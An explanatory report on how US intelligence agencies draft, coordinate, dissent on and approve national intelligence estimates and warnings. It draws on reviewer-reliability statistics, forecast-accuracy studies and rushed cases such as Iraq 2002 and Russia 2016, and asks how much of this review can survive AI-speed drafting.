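# Interagency review of intelligence estimates and warnings when AI works faster than the reviewers

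## How is an estimate or warning agreed between agencies, and where does the time go?

An intelligence estimate is a written judgment on a question that the known facts do not settle, such as whether a foreign government will build a nuclear weapon or how long it will stay in power. A warning is a message that a harmful event may be coming, sent so that someone can act before it happens. In the United States, several agencies check the most important estimates and many warnings before they reach the president and other officials. This review takes from hours to more than a year. AI systems can now draft an assessment in seconds, and a warning may be useful for only a few minutes, so it is uncertain how much of the review agencies can keep at that speed.

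### The agencies and the council

Intelligence officers distinguish raw material, such as an intercepted call, a satellite photograph or an informant's report, from finished intelligence. An analyst writes finished intelligence for a decision-maker after weighing the raw material and deciding what it means. The most formal kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question about the future or the unknown.

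There are eighteen of these agencies. The CIA is the best known. The National Security Agency intercepts communications, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reads satellite imagery, and the Defense Intelligence Agency serves the Pentagon. The State Department has a small analytic office, the Bureau of Intelligence and Research. The armed services, the FBI and several other departments also have intelligence arms. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates them. Congress created it after investigators found that the CIA, the FBI and others had failed to share what they knew about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001.

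Officials use the word "review" loosely for several checks. Inside an agency, an analyst's supervisors and editors read the draft and answer for its quality. During coordination, analysts at other agencies read the draft, change it, agree to it or record a dissent. Approval comes last, when senior officials accept the text for release.

The National Intelligence Council (NIC), a body of senior analysts within ODNI, coordinates NIEs. Its members, the national intelligence officers, each cover a region or a subject. *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) lists fourteen such posts, from Africa to weapons of mass destruction. The Director of National Intelligence appoints the officers from the agencies, universities, business and think tanks. *Change and Continuity* (Kojm, 2015), written by the council's chair from 2009 to 2014, describes the officer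 as the lead analyst for all the agencies, who plans, assigns and edits the work and presents it to policymakers.

### One estimate, step by step

*The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate* (Kent, 1976) gives the fullest account of the procedure. Sherman Kent ran the Board of National Estimates, the National Intelligence Council's predecessor at the CIA, from 1952 to 1967. The procedure has gained some checks since then, but the steps follow much the same order in the Council on Foreign Relations' modern outline, *National Intelligence Estimates*.

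A senior official, a military commander or the chair of a congressional committee may request an estimate, or the council may propose one itself, and the Director of National Intelligence authorises it. This step filters out papers that are not worth the effort. In Kent's time the agencies could manage about fifty full estimates a year. They produced more than seventy in some crisis years, many of them short and rushed, but Kent thought it madness to plan for that number. Even if the drafters could write so many, the agency heads had no time to clear them, so the chairman's main task in scheduling meetings was to turn down requests.

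The council then writes the terms of reference, an outline that sets the questions, the scope, the period to cover, who drafts what and when the paper is due. The outline is meant to stop the agencies from answering the wrong question. Kent's staff sometimes took it back to the person who had asked for the estimate, who did not always know what he wanted. In the early 1950s, agency representatives with a background in research fought the terms of an estimate on French prospects in Indochina because it called for no study of ports, railways or telecommunications. The dispute continued from one outline to the next for months, until the head of the CIA raised it with the agency chiefs. By the end of the decade, agreeing on the terms sometimes took a few minutes.

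Next the agencies send written contributions setting out what they know about the subject, including evidence the drafter lacks. This can be the slowest part of the procedure. For an estimate on East-West trade, an economic subcommittee had to draw on more than twenty departments and agencies, and its contribution took a year. Agencies grew tired of writing long papers and finding only fragments of them in the final text. As the agencies' research staffs shrank in the 1960s, Kent's office relied more on spoken contributions, which replaced days or weeks of research and writing with an afternoon's discussion. Written contributions remained essential for military and technical subjects.

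The next step is drafting. Kent's own staff used to write the text, but now the national intelligence officer picks a lead drafter, often from one of the agencies. Kent's unwritten rules were to keep the paper short, put brief conclusions at the front and leave out any fact that did not support an important argument. He also worried about vague words. A 1951 estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility", and when Kent and a colleague asked the board members what odds they had in mind, the answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. He responded with a scale on which "probable" meant about 75 percent, give or take 12.

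Before the draft goes out to the agencies, the other national intelligence officers criticise it, as they earlier criticised its outline. The council made this peer review compulsory after the failed 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. Kojm found that it brought in knowledge the specialists lacked. The officer for economics, for example, improved papers on Russia and Egypt by explaining how investors saw those countries. Separately, the agencies that collected the intelligence check that the draft relies only on sources they trust. Since the Iraq estimate, the heads of these agencies have also had to submit formal assessments of how strong and credible those sources are.

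The agencies' own experts then study the draft and send representatives to a coordination meeting, where they go through the text line by line. In Kent's account, the chairman would ask for general comments, get complaints about particular sentences instead, and turn to the first paragraph. Good representatives brought sheets with the unsatisfactory wording crossed out and a replacement written in, while poor ones objected that a passage made them uncomfortable but could not say why. The chairman could cut discussion short but did so sparingly, since a representative who lost could appeal to his own chief, who could reopen the point in front of all the other chiefs. The meeting is where one agency's specialists can catch another's factual errors and where people with no stake in a weak argument can challenge it.

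For an NIE, the last step is approval by the National Intelligence Board, which the Director of National Intelligence chairs and on which each agency has a seat. Kojm, who ran the board's meetings for the director, tried to settle most disputes beforehand so that the principals had only one or two points to argue over. He twice cancelled a meeting because the disagreements were too large to resolve there. The council's chairman or vice chairman could approve all its other papers alone.

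### What a dissent is

A dissent is one agency's recorded disagreement, printed beside the joint judgment. Dissents exist because an estimate is one official's judgment. Under the rules Kent worked by, that official was the Director of Central Intelligence, who headed both the CIA and the wider group of agencies. The agency chiefs could not outvote him, even as a majority, but he could not make them agree. In the early years, representatives of three agencies sometimes united against a passage and demanded that their version become the main text, with the board's version in a footnote. The board refused. An estimate is still formally the position of one official, now the Director of National Intelligence.

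Kent considered dissent indispensable. He thought the agencies would have produced platitudes if they had bargained their way to a text that suited everyone, and would have rebelled if the director had forced his text on them. Dissent also saved time, because a representative who saw that he had lost could record his objection in a footnote and let the paper move on. Kent attributed the disagreements to different judgments about what the evidence meant, and could not remember a case in which any party had lacked the relevant information.

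Some judgments suited the interests of the agency that made them. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force wanted a large fleet of B-52 bombers, and its intelligence chief dissented from an estimate that the Soviet Union would expand its own heavy bomber force only modestly. Kent suspected a link but was cautious about attributing motives, since officers who had spent their lives in a service tended to equate its strength with the country's safety.

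Dissenters could write at almost any length, and custom barred only insults and reminders that they had been right before. In 1962 the State Department's intelligence chief wrote nearly a thousand words rejecting an entire estimate on Laos.

During a briefing on Soviet military strength, a senior Air Force officer told President Eisenhower that he disagreed with one of the findings. Eisenhower asked whether the objection appeared in a footnote. It did not, so he had the paper withdrawn and coordinated again. No other agency shared the officer's view, and it went into the estimate as a dissent.

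The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* explains that the National Security Act provides for alternative views in estimates "whenever the Council considers appropriate". A 2004 reform also obliges the Director of National Intelligence to bring differences in judgment to policymakers' attention. Important disagreements, and the reasons for them, now belong in the key judgments at the front of an estimate, because those few pages are the only part Kojm expected every senior reader to see.

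### The nine tradecraft standards

Analysts also work to written rules about the quality of a paper, whether or not a second agency ever reads it. These are the tradecraft standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which ODNI first issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. In plain words, they ask an analyst to:

1. describe how good and how credible the sources, data and methods are;
2. state how uncertain the main judgments are, and why;
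3. keep reported information apart from the analyst's own assumptions and judgments;
4. weigh other explanations and other possible outcomes;
5. address what the reader needs to know, and what follows from the judgment;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain whether the judgment differs from earlier ones, and why;
8. make accurate judgments;
9. use maps, charts and other visuals where they help.

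For the second standard, the directive sets a fixed scale of words, much as Kent wanted, although its range for "probable", 55 to 80 percent, is somewhat lower than his. A careful editor can check a draft against most of the standards by reading it beside its sources, but nobody can grade a forecast's accuracy until the outcome is known. Other agencies can add most on the fourth standard, because an analyst who has overlooked an explanation will not usually notice that it is missing.

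### Where the time goes

Published timings for whole estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty.

| Estimate | Time taken | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Average NIE, 1950s and 1960s | Six to eight weeks | Kent |
| Large papers on the Soviet military, same period | Six to eight months | Kent |
| "Fast track", as the Senate Intelligence Committee described it in 2004 | Two to three weeks | Council on Foreign Relations |
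| "Normal track" | Four to eight weeks | Council on Foreign Relations |
| "Long track" | Two months or more | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Terrorist threats to the US homeland, 2007 | About eight months | OODA Loop |
| Iran's nuclear programme, 2007 | Seventeen months | Council on Foreign Relations |

An account on the website of the security consultancy OODA Loop gives dates for the stages of the homeland estimate. From October 2006 the council held roundtables with agency experts to work out the terms of reference. Drafters from several agencies then wrote the text and had a draft ready for the other agencies in May 2007. The coordination meetings took several days. Collectors checked the use of their sources, two outside experts read the final product, and the board approved it on 21 June.

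The agencies spent about seven months deciding what to ask and writing the answer. Reading, arguing over and approving the draft took another three to seven weeks, and the representatives met for only a few days of that. This is a single case, and neither Kent nor the Senate's tracks break down the total in the same way. But it agrees with Kent's stories, in which the long delays came from contributions and from quarrels over the outline. A faster drafter would shorten the part that took longest here, but not the meetings or the wait for agency heads to be available.

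The elapsed time also includes time spent on other work. Kent insisted that nobody coasted during his six to eight weeks, but the people involved had other duties, and so do their successors. National intelligence officers manage estimates and also prepare the director for White House meetings, and the council's output for those meetings tripled between 2010 and 2014.

The longer a paper takes, the more likely it is that something will happen that makes its authors reopen it. In June 2007, when work on the Iran estimate was far advanced, analysts received new intelligence and had to review the text again. The new checks on sources and fuller treatment of disagreement that followed the Iraq estimate also added time. The Iran paper was roughly 140 pages long, with extensive source notes and alternative hypotheses, and had a reputation as the most rigorous NIE the agencies had produced.

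### Daily briefs and warnings

Most coordinated intelligence moves much faster than an NIE. Under Kojm the council's output shifted towards short papers, including a memorandum of exactly two pages. The agencies can also write a special estimate, a short NIE on a single urgent question. The President's Daily Brief, a set of short items on current events, follows a fixed daily schedule. Analysts write during the day and send their items to counterparts in other agencies for comment. Editors finish the text in the evening or overnight, and briefers take it to the president and a few other senior officials in the morning. Coordination fits into a day because each item is short, draws on a small amount of reporting and usually adds to a subject the same analysts discussed the week before. If an item is not ready, the analysts can usually hold it for the next day's edition.

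The timetable for a warning depends on the decision window, which is the time between the moment a warning becomes possible and the last moment at which acting on it still helps. The window for a planned attack may be weeks, so the agencies can coordinate as they would for any other paper. For a missile launch it is minutes, so a duty officer in one agency sends what is known, the recipient decides whether to act, and other agencies add their views afterwards. The rules have long allowed for this. A 1948 directive let the CIA issue its most urgent reports without coordination, provided that each one carried a note saying so and went through the normal procedure later.

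Length matters less in these comparisons than the kind of disagreement the agencies are likely to have. Two analysts can settle by telephone whether a report of troop movements is reliable, but deciding whether those movements mean war takes judgment, and disputes of that kind filled Kent's meetings.

### The council since 2025

This work needs staff, and their number has fallen sharply. ODNI had about 2,000 employees in January 2025. That August its director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a reorganisation. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that she was closing the Strategic Futures Group, the council's long-range forecasting unit. ODNI said in a fact sheet that it would move core functions of three centres, on foreign influence, weapons proliferation and cyber threats, into the council and another part of the office. Griffin's *Estimating the estimators*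 reports that the council itself moved to ODNI headquarters.

Gabbard had already dismissed the council's chair and vice chair in 2025, after the council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua. That finding undercut the president's legal case for deporting alleged members. The council kept working, and in March 2026 the press reported its assessment that even a large US assault was unlikely to bring down Iran's government.

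Larger losses came in June 2026, when about twenty of the council's staff left or lost their posts, including senior officers who oversaw analysis on Russia, China and Europe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026). The official who effectively led the council went on administrative leave. By late July ODNI had little more than half the staff it had at the start of 2025, according to congressional aides cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). The administration did not publish details of the cuts, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the people who check papers against the tradecraft standards remain.

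The losses directly affect the timetable. Most of the council's staff were career officers on loan from the CIA and other agencies, and they wrote the outlines, chaired the meetings and recorded the dissents. An AI system can help with an outline, but it cannot so easily replace an officer whom the other agencies trust to treat them fairly. Kent thought the whole process depended on that trust.

Sources told the New York Times that Jay Clayton, who became director in August 2026, wants to return the office to its traditional work of coordinating the agencies (cited in Palmer, 2026, *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*). NBC News reported that in early November he was asking some of the officers his predecessors had sent back to their home agencies to return (cited in Lynch, 2026, *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings*).

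## Does review by several agencies make a judgment better?

Several reviewers grade a paper more consistently than one does, and forecasters who discuss their reasoning do somewhat better than those who work alone. It is less certain whether agreement between agencies makes an estimate more accurate. The officials who first argued about this question relied on their own experience, and later studies of accuracy had no unreviewed papers for comparison.

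### The argument over coordination

Kent thought the meetings were worthwhile. Representatives caught errors and expanded points that the drafter had covered too briefly, and far-fetched arguments failed once people from other agencies had examined the evidence. He believed coordination improved many more estimates than it harmed, though he admitted that this opinion was unfashionable. One of his colleagues thought every change to his own drafts made them worse.

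Kent thought that agreement among the agencies more than made up for a paper coming out a little worse. An intelligence chief whose view had been heard, even if only in a footnote, had less reason to take a rival version privately to his superiors. This benefit does not depend on accuracy, because officials need a common text to plan from whether or not coordination has corrected any mistakes in it.

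The best-known attack on the system came from Ray Cline, who had helped to set up the estimating machinery in 1951. His article *Is Intelligence Over-coordinated?* appeared in the Fall 1957 issue of the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*, whose editorial board Kent chaired. Cline complained that the law had told the CIA to coordinate the agencies' activities, but the agencies were coordinating sentences instead. By his account, every representative felt obliged to strike out anything that contradicted, or might seem to contradict, a view held in his own agency. Representatives then traded, each giving up a phrase that another disliked in return for the removal of one he disliked himself. With five or six of them at the table, the text was reduced to what everyone would accept and gave the views of "nobody in particular". It was also stale, since even a "crash" estimate usually took about two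 weeks.

Cline wanted the agencies to work together, and he credited coordinated estimates with giving officials a "floor of common knowledge". Before these estimates existed, a single agency could take a preposterous theory about Soviet intentions to the highest level without anyone asking whether other analysts believed it.

Cline took his remedy from the Army. In the 1930s a War Department officer had to get formal concurrence from every other staff division whose interests his paper touched, and papers moved so slowly that some officers despaired of being ready for war. The Army replaced concurrence with consultation, so the author showed the paper to the other divisions, dealt with any reasonable objection and remained responsible for the result. Cline wanted estimates to work the same way, with one author who consulted widely and dissenters who wrote their objections in their own words.

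R. J. Smith, a CIA colleague, replied in the same issue with *Coordination and Responsibility*. Smith argued that estimates now fed directly into the National Security Council's policy papers, so several groups of planners had to read each sentence in exactly the same way, and that prose that precise loses its personal flavour whoever writes it. Smith also argued that if each agency sent its own estimate, the president would have to decide which to believe.

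Smith flatly denied that coordination produced the lowest common denominator. The CIA's draft already had a structure when the meeting began, so other agencies could adjust it easily but could change its main judgments only by persuading the CIA. If persuasion failed, they could dissent. Smith conceded that dissents were hard to obtain. A representative had to accept being in the minority and then stand alone in a footnote, and at each step he became convinced again that one more try would win the others over.

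Smith reported that twenty-four routine estimates took between 62 and 285 days, and that coordination meetings accounted for under ten percent of that time on average. Most papers needed about two days of meetings. His figures understate the time spent on coordination because they leave out the hours that the agencies spent studying the draft beforehand. He also pointed out that an estimate looking a year or more ahead should still be useful after an eight-week delay.

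Kent's account supports Cline on one point. He wrote that accommodating people who almost agreed with a draft inevitably blunted some of its crisp wording. Keith Clark, who worked in Kent's office for twenty years, traced part of the trouble to Allen Dulles, who headed the CIA from 1953 to 1961 and insisted that an estimate give one best answer to every question. In the mid-1960s drafters began to state a judgment, give the reasons for it, and then explore how it might prove wrong. Clark thought this was a breakthrough, and it required no change to the meetings. Some of the flatness that Cline disliked may therefore have come from the demand for a single answer, regardless of how many people were at the meetings.

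Cline and Smith both wanted consultation and clear dissents, but they differed over whether the other agencies had to agree to the wording before a paper went out. This matters most when time is short, because an author can set a deadline for comments but not for agreement.

### How consistently reviewers grade

The tradecraft standards in ICD 203 give reviewers a common measure of quality. *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop 2024), a paper from the intelligence agencies' own university, describes how ODNI evaluators grade a sample of each agency's papers on a four-point scale for each standard. The grades have risen steadily over the years. Bishop reports that the standards' supporters and many of their critics think the standards improve the weakest analysis but may not improve the best.

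Grades mean little if evaluators grade the same report differently. A University of Melbourne study published in 2019, funded by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, tested how well evaluators agree. Fifteen people graded 64 short intelligence reports over four days, using the scale that ODNI's own evaluators use. The researchers left out one standard, on whether a judgment differs from earlier ones, because the reports had no predecessors. In two hours of training, the raters graded sample reports in groups of three and argued until they agreed on how to read the criteria. They then worked alone and could not discuss the reports.

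The researchers measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than disagreement among the raters. By a common convention, values under 0.40 are poor and values from 0.60 to 0.74 are good. The correlation was 0.37 for a single rater, 0.61 for the average of three raters, and 0.90 for the average of all fifteen. The researchers advised using at least three raters.

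An old formula from psychological testing, the Spearman-Brown formula, explains why the average improves. Suppose that each score is the report's quality plus the rater's own error. Call the variance of quality across reports T and the variance of the errors E, so that one rater's reliability, r, is T / (T + E). If the raters' errors are independent, averaging k raters leaves T alone and shrinks the error variance to E / k. The reliability of the average is then T / (T + E / k), which rearranges to:

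r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

For three raters and r = 0.366, the top line is 1.098 and the bottom line is 1.732, which gives 0.63.

| Raters | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 (starting value) | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The formula automatically matches the result for fifteen raters, because the figures for one rater and for fifteen come from the same calculation on the same scores. The smaller groups are a better check, and their figures were slightly below the formula's values.

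For five raters the formula gives a reliability of 0.74, so an office that cuts its reviewers from five to one halves the reliability of their verdict. Reliability falls by 0.11 when the office goes from five reviewers to three, and by another 0.27 when it goes from three to one. If the scores follow a bell curve, five raters would put two randomly chosen reports in the same order as a very large panel about 83 percent of the time, compared with about 71 percent for one rater.

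Better criteria can also reduce the number of reviewers needed. Raters scored the standard on maps and charts very inconsistently. When the researchers dropped it, the reliability of three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76, about what six raters achieved on the full list of standards.

The raters were not intelligence officers but people who had, or were studying for, postgraduate degrees in the humanities. They knew how to mark essays but had never used the tradecraft standards. The problems were invented, and each came with all the information needed to solve it. Platform developers, junior analysts and people who had answered a Facebook advertisement wrote the reports. Experienced evaluators might agree more often, but real intelligence papers are harder to judge, and the researchers did not know which effect would be larger. The exact figures may not apply to a working agency, but averaging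 the ratings of independent readers should still help.

That gain shrinks if the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose, as before, that true quality accounts for 0.366 of the variation in one reviewer's scores, but that half of the rest comes from errors all the reviewers share, such as those caused by a false report that every agency has read. Five such reviewers would agree closely, and their apparent reliability would be about 0.92, but true quality would account for only 0.49 of the variation in their average score. That share would never pass 0.54, however many reviewers the office added.

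The agencies in Kent's disputes all had the same evidence, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. After the Defense Intelligence Agency opened in 1961, Kent was glad that the Army, Navy and Air Force intelligence chiefs still took part in the estimates, because they brought slightly different information and very different interpretations of it.

Coordination also differs from the Melbourne experiment because the agencies talk to each other. Discussion lets one specialist correct another, but it also lets a confident speaker sway the others, so their opinions are no longer independent. If an office collects written comments before the representatives meet, it can get some of the benefits of both independent opinions and discussion.

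Fifteen reviewers could also agree on a high grade for a paper that later proves wrong. Because the outcome is usually still unknown, ODNI's scale grades the standard for accurate judgments only by whether a judgment is unclear, conditional or unconditional. The Melbourne raters' scores on this standard bore little relation to their scores on the others. They complained that the scale rewarded headings and neat separation of material even when the reasoning was weak. One rater described a report that scored highly for its clear message even though it never addressed the question.

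### How accurate are reviewed forecasts?

Finding out whether judgments are true requires recording them and comparing them with what happens, which intelligence agencies have seldom done. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, found that many intelligence officers resisted the idea and preferred critical review. Some analysts told MITRE, the non-profit research organisation where the three worked, that a forecast may fail because officials read it and prevented the event. This objection is fair for some warnings but much weaker for the many forecasts about events that the reader's government cannot influence.

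The best evidence comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that fifteen government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a probability in the internal version of their reports, and experts from outside the unit later determined what had happened. In about 94 percent of the forecasts, the analysts had given a probability above 50 percent to an event that happened or below 50 percent to one that did not.

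The forecasts also did well on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. The analysts scored 0.074, while always giving the overall frequency of events in this set would have scored 0.24. Their forecasts accounted for 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best experts in Philip Tetlock's study of political prediction.

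The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Making their forecasts more extreme, for example by reading 75 percent as 90 percent and 25 percent as 10 percent, cut the typical gap between the stated odds and how often the events happened from about 13 percentage points to under 5. The bias was stronger on difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. Cline might have recognised this caution, but the analysts did not rely on vague odds, since few of their forecasts fell between 40 and 60 percent. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are cautious because they have to defend their work to managers and other sceptical readers.

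Each forecast went through this kind of review. The analyst's manager checked it, and analysts usually consulted other experts and officials while drafting. But the study had no unreviewed forecasts for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the accuracy came from review. The comparison with Tetlock's experts cannot show this either, because the two groups answered different questions. The papers also came from a single office and were not joint estimates. *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel, Barnes and Richards, 2014) examined 1,422 forecasts from a mix of such memoranda and interdepartmental committee reports. Taken together, these forecasts were also accurate and underconfident.

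Vague wording was a larger problem in a later set of forecasts. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) began with 3,622 verbal forecasts but could score only 2,013, because the other 44 percent were too imprecise. The scored forecasts had good accuracy, and those in the key judgments were as accurate as those in the rest of the text. These counts don't show whether the vagueness came from the analysts or their reviewers. Even clear words can mislead, as Kent learned when readers took "a serious possibility" to mean different odds. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that forecasts lost a good deal of accuracy when readers supplied their own meanings for the probability terms.

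A forecasting tournament that US intelligence paid for provides evidence that working together helps. A group at the University of Pennsylvania collected more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions about world events. According to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*, teams performed about ten percent better than people working alone. The team members shared information and discussed their reasons, as Cline wanted analysts to do, but they did not have to defend an agency's position.

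Another study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared the accuracy of 41 reports agreed by analysts from several agencies with that of a classified prediction market. It tested two finished methods against each other, but a test that scores the same judgment before and after other agencies have worked on it is still missing. The Canadian method would make this test easy. The drafter could attach a private probability to each key judgment before the coordination meeting, and the agencies could attach another to the agreed text.

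## What goes wrong when coordination is squeezed into days?

The evidence on cutting coordination short comes from hurried papers that investigators and reporters later examined. Three of them are the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, the December 2016 assessment of Russian interference in the US election, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's first report on the damage from the June 2025 US air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites.

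In the first two cases, the agencies lost caveats, second readings and alternative explanations because they were rushed. It is harder to show that rushing led them to a wrong answer. The Iraq estimate was badly wrong, but mainly because of sources and assumptions that went back years. Nobody has shown that the main findings of the other two papers were false.

### Iraq's weapons, 2002

In September 2002, as Congress debated war with Iraq, several senators asked for an NIE on the country's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The agencies had never written one on that subject alone, and their last thorough joint paper on it was almost two years old. George Tenet, who headed the CIA and the wider group of agencies, ordered a "crash project" on 12 September, according to an extract from his memoir on the website 911plus. The estimate came out nineteen days later, on 1 October.

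The main account of how quickly the estimate was produced is *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on prewar intelligence about Iraq. The officer who ran the estimate testified that such papers normally took months. The National Intelligence Council's vice chairman recalled that CIA staff had agreed on the due date with the committee, but neither side had a record of a deadline.

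To finish on time, three people drafted separate sections from a mixture of earlier papers. A team of former senior intelligence officers reviewed the result for the CIA, and Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, reported that drafting it this way made consistent standards of evidence "next to impossible". The agencies then held a two-day coordination meeting. Smith's figures from the 1950s suggest that two days was normal for a routine estimate, but this meeting had to cover every kind of Iraqi weapon, the means of delivering them, military doctrine and terrorism. The agencies also lost most of the time they would normally have had before and after the meeting. An analyst from the Department of Energy said the process usually took four to six months and several meetings, and that this time much of the scientific debate never happened.

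Analysts told the committee's staff what the rushed review had missed. A CIA chemical weapons analyst said her colleagues had wanted to reread the draft after every agency had entered its changes, which would have given them another chance to correct the key judgments. These stated flatly that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons, and two CIA analysts said they would have preferred wording such as "we assess" or "we judge". The body of the paper was more cautious, and a State Department analyst considered this mismatch serious because many people read only the key judgments. A CIA nuclear analyst regretted that a sentence about Iraq's pursuit of African uranium had no caveat, and thought the pace had contributed to the mistake.

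Another State Department analyst disagreed with the judgment that Iraq probably meant its new drones to deliver biological agents. The Air Force had already written a footnote dissenting from that judgment, but he did not join it. He blamed the speed of the process.

Other dissents survived. The State Department and the Department of Energy both rejected the majority's view that Iraq wanted a shipment of aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Energy's analysts had published their opinion of the tubes more than a year earlier, so they had a position ready. The WMD Commission, a presidential panel that investigated the failure, concluded in its 2005 *Case Study* that the dissents were at least somewhat closer to the truth than the majority view. A three-week schedule seems to give agencies time to restate disagreements they have already developed but little chance to discover new ones.

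The commission found that the estimate was wrong on almost every important point. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no biological stockpile, no substantial chemical stockpile and no attempt to revive the nuclear programme after 1991. The Senate committee concluded that more time might have allowed analysts to correct minor inaccuracies, but it did not believe that the rush had caused any of the fundamental flaws. Most of the analysts agreed that their main judgments would have been the same with more time. Their view carries some weight because they could have blamed the deadline for their errors.

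The commission acknowledged that time pressure "may have hampered" the normal review, but it mainly blamed poor collection, untested assumptions and weak checks on sources. The dates support that view. The judgment on biological weapons depended largely on an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. The Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001, long before anyone asked for the estimate.

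The agencies were also slow to correct themselves after the deadline. In October 2002, after the estimate came out, the State Department's intelligence office warned that documents describing an Iraqi uranium purchase from Niger might not be genuine. The CIA took months to examine them. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, received copies, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. The CIA withdrew its reports on the deal in April 2003, after the invasion had begun.

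On the usual timetable of four to six months, the estimate would have appeared between January and March 2003. By then some intelligence officers had serious doubts about Curveball, but nobody passed them to Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was trying to remove weak material from the speech he would give to the United Nations making the case against Iraq. Extra months would have helped only if someone had used them to recheck the sources and told the drafters what they found.

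Tenet made the more modest claim that, with an earlier start, the agencies would have done better at showing what they did and did not know. This is plausible, because the estimate's main fault in presentation was that it hid how little evidence the agencies had. The drafters admitted on page 13 that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the 1991 Gulf War, but only after stating twice that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

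The rush did its least obvious harm by encouraging the drafters to reuse text. Old papers were the quickest source, and the agencies had already approved their wording. One CIA analyst said his team could hardly argue with sentences it had written itself. The commission described the result as "layering", in which analysts build one judgment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. For example, the estimate's figure of up to 500 tons of chemical weapons came largely from gaps in Iraq's own accounts and from its capacity to make such weapons. An AI system that drafts from an archive of approved papers could make the same mistake in seconds.

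### Russian interference, 2016

On 6 December 2016 President Obama asked the intelligence agencies for a full account of what they knew about Russian interference in that year's election, to be finished before he left office on 20 January. The CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI wrote the paper under the authority of the Director of National Intelligence. The most highly classified version was dated 30 December, 24 days after the request, and a public version followed on 6 January.

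In May 2025 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered a review by the agency's own analysts. The *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* found that the assessment's main authors had less than a week to draft it and less than two days to coordinate it formally. The agencies held one meeting in person, on 19 December 2016, and went through the text line by line. Most participants first saw the draft and the sensitive reporting behind it at or just before that meeting. Several told the reviewers that they had felt "jammed". The NSA's director at the time, Mike Rogers, wrote to his CIA counterpart, John Brennan, that NSA analysts were not "fully comfortable" with the time they had been given.

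The next round of checks took place over the holidays. Because the material was so secret, officials had to read it on paper, in copies that couriers carried between offices and buildings. The reviewers thought this probably led people to focus on wording and sourcing, since larger changes to the argument would have taken too long. One of the lead authors was surprised that such a long and prominent paper changed so little. The national intelligence officer for Russia, who would normally have run the process, received the final draft a few hours before publication.

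Even so, the one-day meeting on 19 December improved the paper by exposing its weakest judgment. The draft had grouped three Russian aims under one finding, all with high confidence. Everyone accepted high confidence for the first two, which were to undermine faith in US democracy and to damage Hillary Clinton. The NSA and some others objected to the third, that President Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win, because the evidence came mainly from a single secret report. The final version stated that judgment separately, with moderate confidence from the NSA and high confidence from the CIA and the FBI.

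The participants did not ask what else might explain the evidence. The NSA had mentioned the possibility of another judgment, but the paper did not describe one. It also left out some credible reports suggesting that Putin cared less about who won. The CIA's reviewers partly blamed the schedule for the missing alternatives, and the officer for Russia said that more time would have let her team look harder for contrary evidence. The reviewers still thought that the paper's reading of the secret report best fitted the raw intelligence, although a senior operations officer said of one clause in that report that "five people read it five ways".

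Material that arrived after the meeting caused further trouble. On 20 December the FBI asked the authors to include a set of unverified reports by a former foreign intelligence officer. CIA analysts objected, and the agencies argued for nine days before putting a summary in an annex. NSA analysts first heard of it on 29 December, the day before the paper was final. The CIA's reviewers criticised the main text for referring to the annex because they thought this made the reports look like supporting evidence.

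The Senate Intelligence Committee was more favourable. The fourth volume of its bipartisan inquiry, *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, found that the tradecraft was proper despite the short schedule. Every witness described the collaboration as open, and none reported political pressure to reach a particular conclusion. The committee considered both positions in the disagreement over confidence reasonable, but the CIA's reviewers later agreed with the NSA's moderate rating.

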